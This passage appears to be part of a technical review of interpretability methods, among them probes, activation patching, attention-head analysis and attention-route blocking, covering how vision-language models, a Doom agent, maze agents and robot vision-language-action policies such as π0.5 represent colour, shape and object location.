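Even a probe that works on new kinds of object may not be detecting the colour in the picture. For *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a usual colour, such as yellow for bananas. They trained probes on some kinds and tested them on the rest.

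With colour photographs, a probe on an image network called DINOv2-B predicted the usual colour for 77.0% of the new kinds of object. With greyscale photographs it was right for 48.6%, and for 43.8% when the researchers also evened out the brightness. Always choosing the most common colour would score 14.0%. The probe therefore reached more than half of its original accuracy with no colour in the image, presumably from shape, texture and other signs of what the object was.

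To check that greyscaling had removed the colour, Chen and colleagues used pictures of objects repainted in unusual colours. After greyscaling, probes could barely predict the new colour but could still predict the object's usual one. A probe for yellow in the Doom agent might likewise be detecting keys, the only yellow objects in the game, rather than the colour itself.

Recolouring an object can test whether a model uses its visible colour. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 64 photographs, each with two objects that the researchers recoloured from red to blue, one at a time. After each edit, they asked about both objects. A model that uses visible colour should change its answer about the recoloured object and keep its answer about the other. The question about the other object is useful because a model that answered "blue" whenever anything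 in the picture was blue would still be right about the recoloured one.

### Replacing hidden states

None of these probes shows that a model uses the colour it encodes. To test whether it does, Yoshida and colleagues found every image position where a probe beat chance, replaced the hidden states there with the average over all images and positions, and asked the model the question again. For comparison, they did the same at an equal number of random positions.

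The table shows how much more replacing the well-probed positions changed accuracy than replacing random ones did, in percentage points. Without intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 78.4% of the questions about node shape, 80.6% of those about edge colour (the colour of an arrow) and 95.3% of those about node colour in flowcharts.

| Layer | Node shape | Edge colour | Node colour, flowcharts |
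|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, early | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Image network, middle | −46.7 | −4.8 | −76.8 |
| Image network, late | −55.7 | −32.9 | −75.4 |
| Language model, first | −52.0 | −28.8 | −44.0 |
| Language model, middle | −10.4 | −30.7 | −29.8 |
| Language model, late | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the simpler diagrams, Yoshida and colleagues found drops for node colour, node shape and edge colour in all four models they tested. The late layers of the language model probably show no effect because the model has already copied the relevant information from the image positions to the text positions.

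This is strong evidence that the model needs the information at those positions, but weaker evidence that it uses the particular signal the probe found, because the average vector also erases the node's shape, letter and everything else stored there. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the positions where a probe can read node A's colour are mostly those that show node A, while random positions are often blank background. The intervention is therefore a lot like covering the node. A more specific intervention would remove only the colour, with a check that the model could still answer questions about shape.

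The study also found that the model encoded some information it apparently did not use. Probes could predict the direction of an arrow better than chance, but the model answered only 53.9% of questions about that direction correctly (guessing would give 50%).

In LLaVA-1.5, probes read a node's attributes better from the blank background than from the node itself. An attention head that took a node's colour from the background would therefore have a map that was bright over empty space.

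### Swapping parts of two images

Swapping hidden states between two runs, called an interchange intervention, can be more precise than erasing them, because researchers can choose runs that differ in only one respect. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used these swaps to find out how a model links a colour to a place.

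Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square in a row from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. In a second image, the red and blue squares have swapped places. The researchers replace the red square's vectors in the first image with the red square's vectors from the second, and do the same for blue. Each position keeps its colour, but the red and blue vectors now come from squares that the image network saw on the opposite side.

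When Cui and colleagues swapped only the patches that showed the squares, Qwen2-VL-7B's answer didn't reliably change. It switched from red to blue when they also swapped the strip of background around each square. Blank patches therefore contain part of the information that red is on the left, and an attention map of the red square would not show that part.

A second experiment separated finding the square from reading its colour. The researchers ran the model on a different image and question, for example one where the correct answer was a black square on the right. They then took the hidden state at the last word of that prompt and inserted it into the original run.

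- Up to layer 19, the swap had no effect, and the model still answered "red".
- From layer 20 to layer 22, it answered "blue", the colour on the right of the original image. The inserted state specified which square to read.
- After layer 22, it answered "black". The inserted state now contained the colour itself.

An attention map that was bright over a square would be compatible with either of the last two stages.

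In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, researchers swapped the keys of two objects inside the model's feature retrieval heads, so that the query for one object matched the other. The model then tended to output the other object's colour. This shows that the heads help determine which object's colour the model outputs. They might do the same for shape, so the result doesn't show that they are specific to colour.

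Cui and colleagues also tested the direction a probe had found, which replacing a whole hidden state does not do. They took the weight vectors of probes trained to read an object's position and added them to every image position in ordinary photographs. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's mistakes about left, right, above and below, compared with 13.1% for random directions. They chose the size of the added vectors separately for each question, but the gains persisted when they chose it on other questions. One could test colour the same way, by adding the "red" direction to the patches of a blue car and checking whether the model called it red while still calling it a car.

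### Attention heads for colour and shape

Researchers test whether an attention head specialises in colour by looking at its output instead of its attention map. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. Its image vector is a sum of contributions from its layers and heads, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with text vectors.

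Their algorithm collects a head's contributions for many images. It then searches 3,498 descriptions for the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in those contributions, removes that direction, and repeats the search. For one head, the top descriptions included a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, so the researchers labelled it "shapes". They labelled another head "colors", but four of its top five descriptions were about charcoal grey, sepia, a white backdrop and black and white, and the other was about red. This head may respond more to the overall look of a photograph than to the colour of an object.

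Gandelsman and colleagues' intervention tested the location label rather than colour or shape. They used photographs of water birds and land birds, some on misleading backgrounds, and replaced the contributions of the location heads with their averages. In a mid-sized CLIP model, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five random sets of ten heads. The result supports the location labels, but the main evidence for the colour and shape labels is that the heads' outputs match the descriptions and can be used to retrieve similar images. The researchers also found that many heads have no clear role.

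In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested whether heads with clear labels matter more. They scored each head by how many of its top five descriptions fitted its label, using three language models as judges. In one CLIP model, switching off the heads that scored five reduced accuracy on a set of small photographs from 78.1% to 63.9%, while switching off those that scored zero or one reduced it to 76.4%. In a larger model, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.3% without the high-scoring heads and to 86.0% without the low-scoring ones. So a clear label is not a reliable sign of importance in every model.

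In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B whose outputs they could best reconstruct from the model's vectors for colour words. Reversing the sign of the top 16 heads' outputs removed almost all colour words from the model's captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Multiplying the outputs by five added colour words, and the caption for the same picture now included "a black and brown dog". The researchers compared each result with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

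These heads clearly influence whether the model mentions colour. It is less clear that they are necessary, because reversing a head changes the model's scores more than removing it would. If a head adds 2 to the score for "pink", removing it reduces that contribution to 0, while reversing it changes the contribution to −2. Basile and colleagues also counted colour words whether or not they named the right colour. A head that made the model more likely to mention some colour, whatever the picture showed, would produce much the same result.

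*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to the Doom agent's gates. The researchers asked a model about either the shape or the colour of an object, and measured how strongly the object's own patches represented each. The patches represented the true shape more strongly when the question was about shape than when it was about colour, and the reverse held for the true colour. The researchers measured the effect of language on the image features, whereas the 2017 heatmap shows only the multipliers.

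### A yellow line, a yellow gem and 1,000 agents

Researchers can also test what an agent has learned by changing the objects and seeing where it goes. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. Most comparisons used agents that had learned to reach a yellow line. For the test, the researchers replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a line of another colour, and recorded which the agent reached first.

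The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes. An agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other. When one object was invisible, this happened about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that they had learned "yellow" and not "line". But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still went for the gem, although their training had not changed.

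Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to images storing colour as separate red, green and blue channels. In their mazes, yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel.

| | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel | visible | visible | absent |
| Green channel | visible | absent | visible |

Suppose an agent uses only the green channel. A red line doesn't show up in that channel, so the agent goes to the yellow gem and appears to care about colour. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright there, but only the line has the familiar shape, so the agent may go to the line and appear to care about shape. The agent works the same way in both tests and never identifies anything as yellow.

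The researchers tested this by removing the background textures and offering the agents a red line or a green line. Preferences were roughly evenly divided. Agents that preferred green over red also tended to prefer the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variance in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, perhaps because it had learned the shape.

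Changing only the random seed also produced rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Researchers studying a single agent could have picked that one, so what one agent has learned is weak evidence about what its training method usually teaches.

The Doom agent's training gave it a stronger incentive to learn colour properly. The maze agents trained with a single object and never had to reject one of the wrong colour, whereas the Doom agent lost reward if it touched a red keycard when the instruction was for a yellow one. A map of the red channel could not separate the two colours by itself, but a red map and a green map could if later layers compared them. The agent would then handle "yellow" correctly without any map that detects yellow, and the gates for "yellow" would look much like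 those for "red" and "green" combined.

Gradually changing an object's hue would reveal more than testing a few fixed colours. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that one VLM represents hues as a loop, as on a colour wheel, but with the shades that people call green bunched together. Its representation of colour seems to follow words more than physical light. For the Doom agent, one could shift a yellow keycard towards red in small steps and record the hue at which "Go to the yellow keycard" stops working.

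### A proposed test of dimension 36

The experiment proposed below would use the same combination of interventions and changed objects to test the 2017 heatmap. If Chaplot and colleagues are right that dimension 36 corresponds to pillars, lowering that one gate should make the agent worse at finding pillars.

1. Place one object of each type (pillar, torch, keycard, skull key and armour) in the easy-mode row, in random order, and give the instruction "Go to the pillar".
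2. Compute the attention vector as usual. Then replace gate 36 with its average value for "torch", "keycard", "skullkey" and "armor", and leave the other 63 gates alone.
3. Let the agent act for up to 30 steps and record which object it reaches, if any. Repeat this in 200 rooms, with and without the edit.
4. In the same rooms, make the corresponding edit to each of the other 63 gates, one at a time.

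Setting the gate to its usual value for other objects is better than setting it to zero, because the later layers may never have encountered a zero there. With 200 rooms, the standard error of each success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Editing all 64 gates takes 12,800 episodes, or at most 384,000 steps, far fewer than the 150 million frames in Chan and colleagues' training run.

Researchers would have picked gate 36 because its value changes so much between pillars and other objects. Editing it therefore makes a large change, which can disrupt an agent whatever the gate does. A second set of comparisons should edit randomly chosen gates by enough to change the gated feature maps by the same total amount as the edit to gate 36.

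Two further instructions would test whether gate 36 specifically carries the type of object. For "Go to the red pillar", the room could contain a red pillar, a red torch, a green pillar, a blue keycard and green armour. If gate 36 carries "pillar" and other gates carry "red", lowering gate 36 should send the agent to the red torch much more often than to the green pillar. If lowering it only caused general confusion, the errors would be spread over all the wrong objects. For "Go to the red object", the room could contain a red pillar and a red torch, both of which would be correct. Raising gate 36 to its value for "pillar" should then make the agent choose the pillar more often.

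The researchers would have to repeat all of this with newly trained agents, say ten with different seeds. Training could link pillars to any gate or to none, so gate 36 may have nothing to do with pillars in a new agent, and the researchers would need a rule for choosing the gate before they watched any episodes. For each gate, they could take its lowest value among the 13 instructions that mention pillars, subtract its highest value among the other 57, and choose the gate with the largest difference. If the difference were negative for every gate in most of the agents, a column for pillars would be a peculiarity of the 2017 run.

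| Result | What it would mean for the 2017 reading |
|---|---|
| Lowering the chosen gate sends the agent to other types of object, comparable edits do much less, and most seeds agree | Supports it |
| The same, but in only one or two of the ten agents | Supports it for those agents, not for the method |
| The agent wanders, runs out of time or makes errors of every kind | Undecided, since the edit may have disrupted steering |
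| Comparable edits to random gates do just as much harm | Counts against a special role for the gate |
| Lowering the gate makes the agent choose pillars more often | Refutes the idea that a high value selects pillars |
| Lowering the gate has no effect | Refutes the idea that the agent needs this gate to find pillars |

The last result would not show that the agent fails to recognise pillars, because other gates might carry the same information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* describes this problem in VLMs. Image information was spread over many heads, so the researchers switched off more than half of them at a time to measure what each contributed.

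The Doom agent allows a neater version of this test. Replacing all 64 gates with their values for "torch" is the same as giving the agent the instruction "Go to the torch", so it should then go to the torch. Researchers could replace the gates in stages, starting with those that differ most between the two instructions, and count how many it takes to redirect the agent. If replacing gate 36 alone were enough, that would strongly support the 2017 reading. If it took thirty gates, the agent would still be using object type, but no single column of the heatmap would correspond to it.

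Even a clear success would leave open what feature map 36 detects. Every pillar in the game is red or green, so the map might respond to something narrower than the shape of a pillar. An experimenter could repaint a pillar blue, a colour the agent has only seen on torches and keys, and place it among blue objects of other types. If the agent went to the blue pillar, and stopped doing so when gate 36 was low, that would be strong evidence that the gate acts on shape.

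## Attention and object choice in robot policies

The proposed test of gate 36 would check it against where the agent goes. Researchers have already run comparable tests on robot policies, where the outcome is which object the gripper closes on.

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" into movements. One VLA, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, appears in most of the experiments below. It combines a VLM, which processes the images and the instruction, with a smaller transformer called the action expert, which takes ten steps to turn random numbers into a short series of movements. The positions that hold these numbers, called action tokens, attend to the image patches and the words.

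A researcher can therefore draw two attention maps over the same image, and the maps need not match. One shows name attention, the weight that the word "ketchup" puts on each image patch. The other shows action attention, the weight that the action tokens put on each patch.

### Heatmaps in current papers

Papers that introduce new robot policies still present attention maps as evidence of grounding. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with the help of a second model that had learned to tell failed attempts from successful ones. When they plotted action attention across several scenes, it was highest on the object the robot was handling. They conclude that attention ties the policy's decisions to the places where robot and object touch rather than to the background.

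Their map colours only the top 3% to 10% of the attention. If 5% of the attention fell on a mug and the other 95% were spread thinly over the table, a viewer would see only a bright mug. The choice of trials matters even more. In an ordinary successful trial, the object named in the instruction is also the one the robot handles, the one nearest the gripper, and the one the demonstrations paired with that scene. A bright spot on that object is compatible with a policy that relies on any of these.

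In *LatBot*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy partly on videos of human hands. They show the attention map with the lowest spatial entropy across all layers and heads. Choosing a map this way yields the sharpest one, even if all the policy's other maps are diffuse.

π0.5 has 18 layers with 8 heads each, which makes 144 maps for every token. Suppose each map had its brightest patch in a random place, and the ketchup covered 5% of the image. About seven maps would then peak on the ketchup by luck, and a researcher who searched for such a map would almost certainly find one. The entropy rule is better than searching by eye, because it ignores where the bright spot falls. But the map it selects may only show an attention sink.

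Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, measured action attention over whole trials instead of choosing a map. They used the LIBERO-10 suite from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Most LIBERO-10 tasks have two parts, such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it". They compared the tenth of the patches with the most attention with the simulator's record of each object's true position. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both areas divided by the number in either. For π0.5, the overlap was 0.14 with the target objects and 0.22 with the objects and the robot together. For OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, it was 0.15 and 0.20.

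These values are well above chance, though they look low. If the brightest tenth of the patches fell at random, the expected overlap with a region covering a share r of the image would be about 0.1r / (0.1 + 0.9r), which never exceeds 0.1. The difference between 0.14 and 0.22 is hard to interpret because chance overlap grows with the size of the region, from 0.03 for a region covering 5% of the image to 0.08 for one covering 30%. Adding the robot to the region would therefore raise the score somewhat even if attention ignored the robot.

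Attention also shifted during the stove task, favouring the stove in the first half and the moka pot in the second. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention follows the structure of the instruction, but the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's action attention to the requested object falls as the gripper gets farther from it, especially in the wrist camera, while name attention in the main camera stays high at any distance. The shift in the stove task may therefore reflect where the arm is rather than which part of the instruction the policy is carrying out.

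### Blocking the routes to the action

Shi and colleagues also tested which connections π0.5 needs. They blocked attention between groups of tokens in every layer and counted how often the robot completed its task, in 200 episodes for each of LIBERO's four suites.

| Blocked connections in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| From actions to image | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
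| From actions to words | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Between image and words | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between image and words, and from actions to words | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

The policy cannot work unless its action tokens attend to the image, but in three of the suites they hardly need to attend to the words.

In the last row, both kinds of connection are blocked, so the instruction has no obvious way to influence the robot's movements. π0.5 still completed 71.5% of the LIBERO-10 episodes and 46% of those in the Object suite, so it must have inferred those tasks from the scene. It could not do this in the Goal suite, because all ten tasks take place in the same scene. Its 10.5% there is about what a robot would score by guessing which of the ten tasks to do.

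Results on LIBERO-10 also show how such a test can mislead. Blocking attention between the image and the words reduced success to zero, but also blocking the actions' access to the words brought it back to 71.5%. Since the second policy had less information than the first, missing information cannot explain the first policy's failure. The words probably misdirected the arm when the image tokens did not incorporate information from them.

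OpenVLA's success, by contrast, fell to zero in every suite when the actions could not attend to the text, and to between 1% and 44% when they could not attend to the image. This is weak evidence that OpenVLA depends on what the instruction means, because its text comes after the image in the sequence. The text positions therefore also carry visual information, and blocking them removes that information along with the instruction.

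Painting the background over the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average, so the policy needs to see the object. But when Shi and colleagues edited the instruction to name a different object, the robot did not consistently switch to it.

### A new request in a familiar scene

Jiang and colleagues ran this last test systematically. They used the ten scenes in LIBERO's Object suite, each with one usual target. In every scene they requested five other objects in turn, all visible and within reach, and recorded which object the arm reached for. They also tested two of the policies on real robots.

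| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

GR00T N1.7 is a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements. This extra training did not make them follow the new request.

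These policies do respond to language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success at the original tasks fell from 98.0% to 11.7% in the Goal suite and from 98.2% to 64.9% in the Object suite. Ignoring text therefore does not adequately explain why the arm tends to choose the old object.

Jiang and colleagues looked for one inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the two policies in which probes could identify the requested object. The probes' task was easy because they used the average hidden state of the instruction's tokens, and the instructions differed only in the name of the object. A probe could succeed by detecting the word "milk", whether or not the policy had found the milk in the image. Jiang and colleagues describe no control task that would distinguish detecting the word from finding the object.

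A second set of probes identified the scene from the same tokens, again almost perfectly. This result is more informative because the same object names recur in several scenes, so the words alone cannot identify the scene. The instruction tokens must therefore contain information from the image.

Jiang and colleagues used UMAP to plot the instruction states of π0.5 for 60 combinations of scene and requested object. Before fine-tuning on LIBERO, the points clustered by requested object. Shared wording can explain this, since all six instructions for milk are identical. After fine-tuning, points in the middle layers clustered by scene, though the first layer still grouped them by object and the last layer partly did. The wording had not changed, so fine-tuning must have caused the new clustering.

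UMAP has some of the same weaknesses as t-SNE, and the setting of 10 neighbours exceeds the size of the groups, which have six members each. A separate analysis gives firmer support. It split the states into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each component the scene and the requested object each explained. From the second layer on, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the object's share in all 12 components.

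### Small shares and a single example

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the instruction contributes to the movements using the norm-based measure, which accounts for the size of the values as well as the attention weights. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23%. They describe these contributions as weak.

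The instruction's and images' shares of attention are hard to compare directly. An instruction has about ten words, whereas two cameras supply π0.5 with 512 image patches. On LIBERO, each word therefore receives roughly 2.6% of the attention on average, while each patch receives less than 0.15%. The images' share also includes some language information, because π0.5's image tokens attend to the instruction before the action tokens attend to the image tokens. A small share can also have a large effect. On RoboTwin, the instruction received only 1.7% of the attention, but replacing it with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%.

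Jiang and colleagues also show one example of attention from the target's name. When the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, this attention stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce both times. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the attention caused the wrong choice, and say that their analyses establish no causal role for attention. One pair of sauces is also little evidence about other objects.

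### Attention that follows a moved object

Zhang and colleagues moved each of nine objects to several new places and measured name attention in several VLAs. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, and compared the attention on the object's patches with the average for the whole image.

| Policy | Attention under the object's own name | Attention when another object is named |
|---|---|---|
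| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

A value of 1 is the image average. If an object covered 2% of the image, a value of 6.38 would mean it received about 13% of the attention on the image. The last column is a control that keeps the patches the same and changes only the name. It rules out the possibility that the object attracts attention simply by standing out.

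This is much better evidence of grounding than a single heatmap, but it doesn't show which attribute π0.5 uses to find the object. Moving the butter rules out only its position. The objects also differ in shape, colour and label, and attention from the butter's name could depend on any of these when it follows the butter around the table.

The arm usually did not follow the requested object when it was moved. In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues swapped that object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. The requested object's training place is the spot it occupied in the demonstrations. π0.5 closed the gripper there in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42. The five other VLAs they tested closed it at the training place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the moved object.

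Zhang and colleagues also kept the scene fixed and changed the request, as Jiang and colleagues had done, but got a different result. π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training in 157 of 200 episodes, and to the scene's original target in only 36. The choice of scenes may explain part of the disagreement. The Object suite has only two training places, so the new object's training place is often where the original target stands. If the arm goes there, the cause could be the scene or a location the policy learned to associate with the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues chose five pairs of scene and request in which the new object's training place was not where the original target stood.

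### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

An object's name can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. On the image route, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in every layer and head, at all ten steps that produce a movement.

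If π0.5 did not use its information about where the object was, blocking the image route should not change how often the arm reached the object. If the direct route was directing the arm to the old location, blocking that route should make the arm reach the object more often.

For this test they counted reaches more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood at the training place of other objects, where the arm might go out of habit, so they did not count closes on the object in those tasks. The results for 200 episodes were:

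| Blocked route | First close on the moved object | First close at the training place | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Completed tasks can outnumber reaches because they include the two tasks that the stricter count leaves out.

Both predictions were correct. The few reaches the arm made depended on the image route, so π0.5 was already using information about the object's new place. The direct route interfered with that use, and blocking it more than doubled the number of reaches. The last row shows that the extra reaches also needed the image route. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches normally, 0 without the image route and 71 without the direct route.

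Cutting connections can make a policy fail for uninteresting reasons, but here one of the cuts made it more successful. In the original scenes, with every object in its usual place, π0.5 without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In the larger repeat, it did so in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route and 213 of 250 without the image route. Either route is usually enough when both lead the policy to the same place, so success on the standard tasks cannot show which one it uses.

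To test what the direct route carries, Zhang and colleagues let the action tokens in the alphabet soup task attend to the instruction for a different object, while the image tokens still had the instruction for soup. The number of episodes in which the gripper first closed at the soup's training location fell from 29 of 50 to 9, and the number in which the arm reached for the soup rose from 21 to 41. In the orange juice task, the arm went to the other object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes with the substituted instruction and in none with the original. This is strong evidence that the direct route carries a remembered location.

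The action-attention map did not reveal the conflict. Without the direct route, the arm reached the moved object more than twice as often, but the action tokens' attention to the object barely changed, at 1.04 times its normal value in the median episode. The other cut lowered attention to 0.54 times its normal value. The map could therefore show that less information about the object was arriving, but not that something else was overriding that information.

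Name attention measures how the words attend to the image, but the image route runs in the opposite direction, from words to image tokens, so blocking it doesn't test the weights in the name-attention map. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by changing only the object's name in the instruction and measuring which image tokens changed. In π0.5, the keys for patches on the named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those for patches elsewhere. In π0, they changed only about half as much as those elsewhere, and blocking the direct route produced no reaches. The two policies usually make the same mistake, but π0.5 makes it after locating the object, which π0 apparently hasn't done.

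### Strengthening the image route

Zhang and colleagues then used the two routes to correct the arm without retraining π0.5. At each step, the action expert predicts a velocity v, which is the direction and amount by which to change the current movement. They replaced it with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g is the part of v that disappears when the main camera's image tokens cannot attend to object names, and v_d is the part that disappears when the action tokens cannot attend to the instruction. With a = 5 and b = 1, the formula strengthens the image route and removes the effect of the direct route. Across all ten tasks with moved objects in the Object suite, the share of episodes with a reach rose from 22.0% to 52.6% under the looser count, and the share with a completed task rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

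The correction helped with only some objects, and name attention was a good indicator of which. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, the object's own name always drew more attention to it than any other name did, and the correction added between 21 and 36 reaches in 50 episodes for each object. For BBQ sauce, another object's name always drew more attention to it than its own name did, and the correction added no reaches. Five objects are too few to establish a rule, but the attention measure agreed with the result of an intervention, and most published heatmaps lack that support.

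Jiang and colleagues' example may be atypical because they changed the request to BBQ sauce, the one object of these five whose name π0.5 fails to connect with the right place. When Zhang and colleagues changed the request in five scenes, name attention was 4.5 times the image average on the newly requested object and 1.0 times the average at the original target's location. Attention that stays on the original target is probably not the usual reason π0.5 picks the wrong object.

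Even with a clear signal from the image, the arm does not always reach the target. For targets more than 30 cm from their training place in the Goal suite, the correction raised the success rate at reaching them from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with a push towards the object's true position raised it to 81%. The policy's own signal therefore often pointed in the right direction but was too weak or too imprecise to bring the arm to the object.

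### Object names and direction words

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which kinds of words affect the action expert, and in which layers. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations, altered the instruction, and measured the error between the velocity that π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 predicted and the velocity that would reproduce the recorded movement. They then restored the original internal state in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer changes the error, that layer carries information from the instruction that matters to the movement.

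Changing a direction word, such as "left" to "right", had a large effect, far larger than replacing an object's name with the name of an object absent from every LIBERO scene. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the correct object.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the instruction sends π0.5 to the place where the named object was during training. The kind of noun probably explains the difference, because the policy can't have learned a place for an object that never appeared in training. Results from Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation. Using one recorded trial per policy, they converted the internal state at each layer into the movement it would produce. In all four policies, naming an object outside the scene generally changed these movements less than naming another visible object. Testing a policy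 only with absent objects could therefore make it look less sensitive to object names than it is.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared every altered prediction with the original demonstration. A large effect means a word influences the movement, but it doesn't show that the robot would move right if the instruction said "right". Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point, because they let the arm move and recorded where it went.

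A gradient-based score that works for one policy may be almost useless for another. Restoring layers one by one is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients and then checked some of the estimates by restoring the layers. The estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but at only 0.089 in π0.5, where the estimates for direction words had the wrong sign in several layers.

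In GR00T N1.7, direction words had some of the largest estimated effects on the movement but hardly changed how similar the internal states were. A cluster plot of those states would probably show "left" and "right" instructions close together, even though the small difference between them greatly affects where the arm goes.
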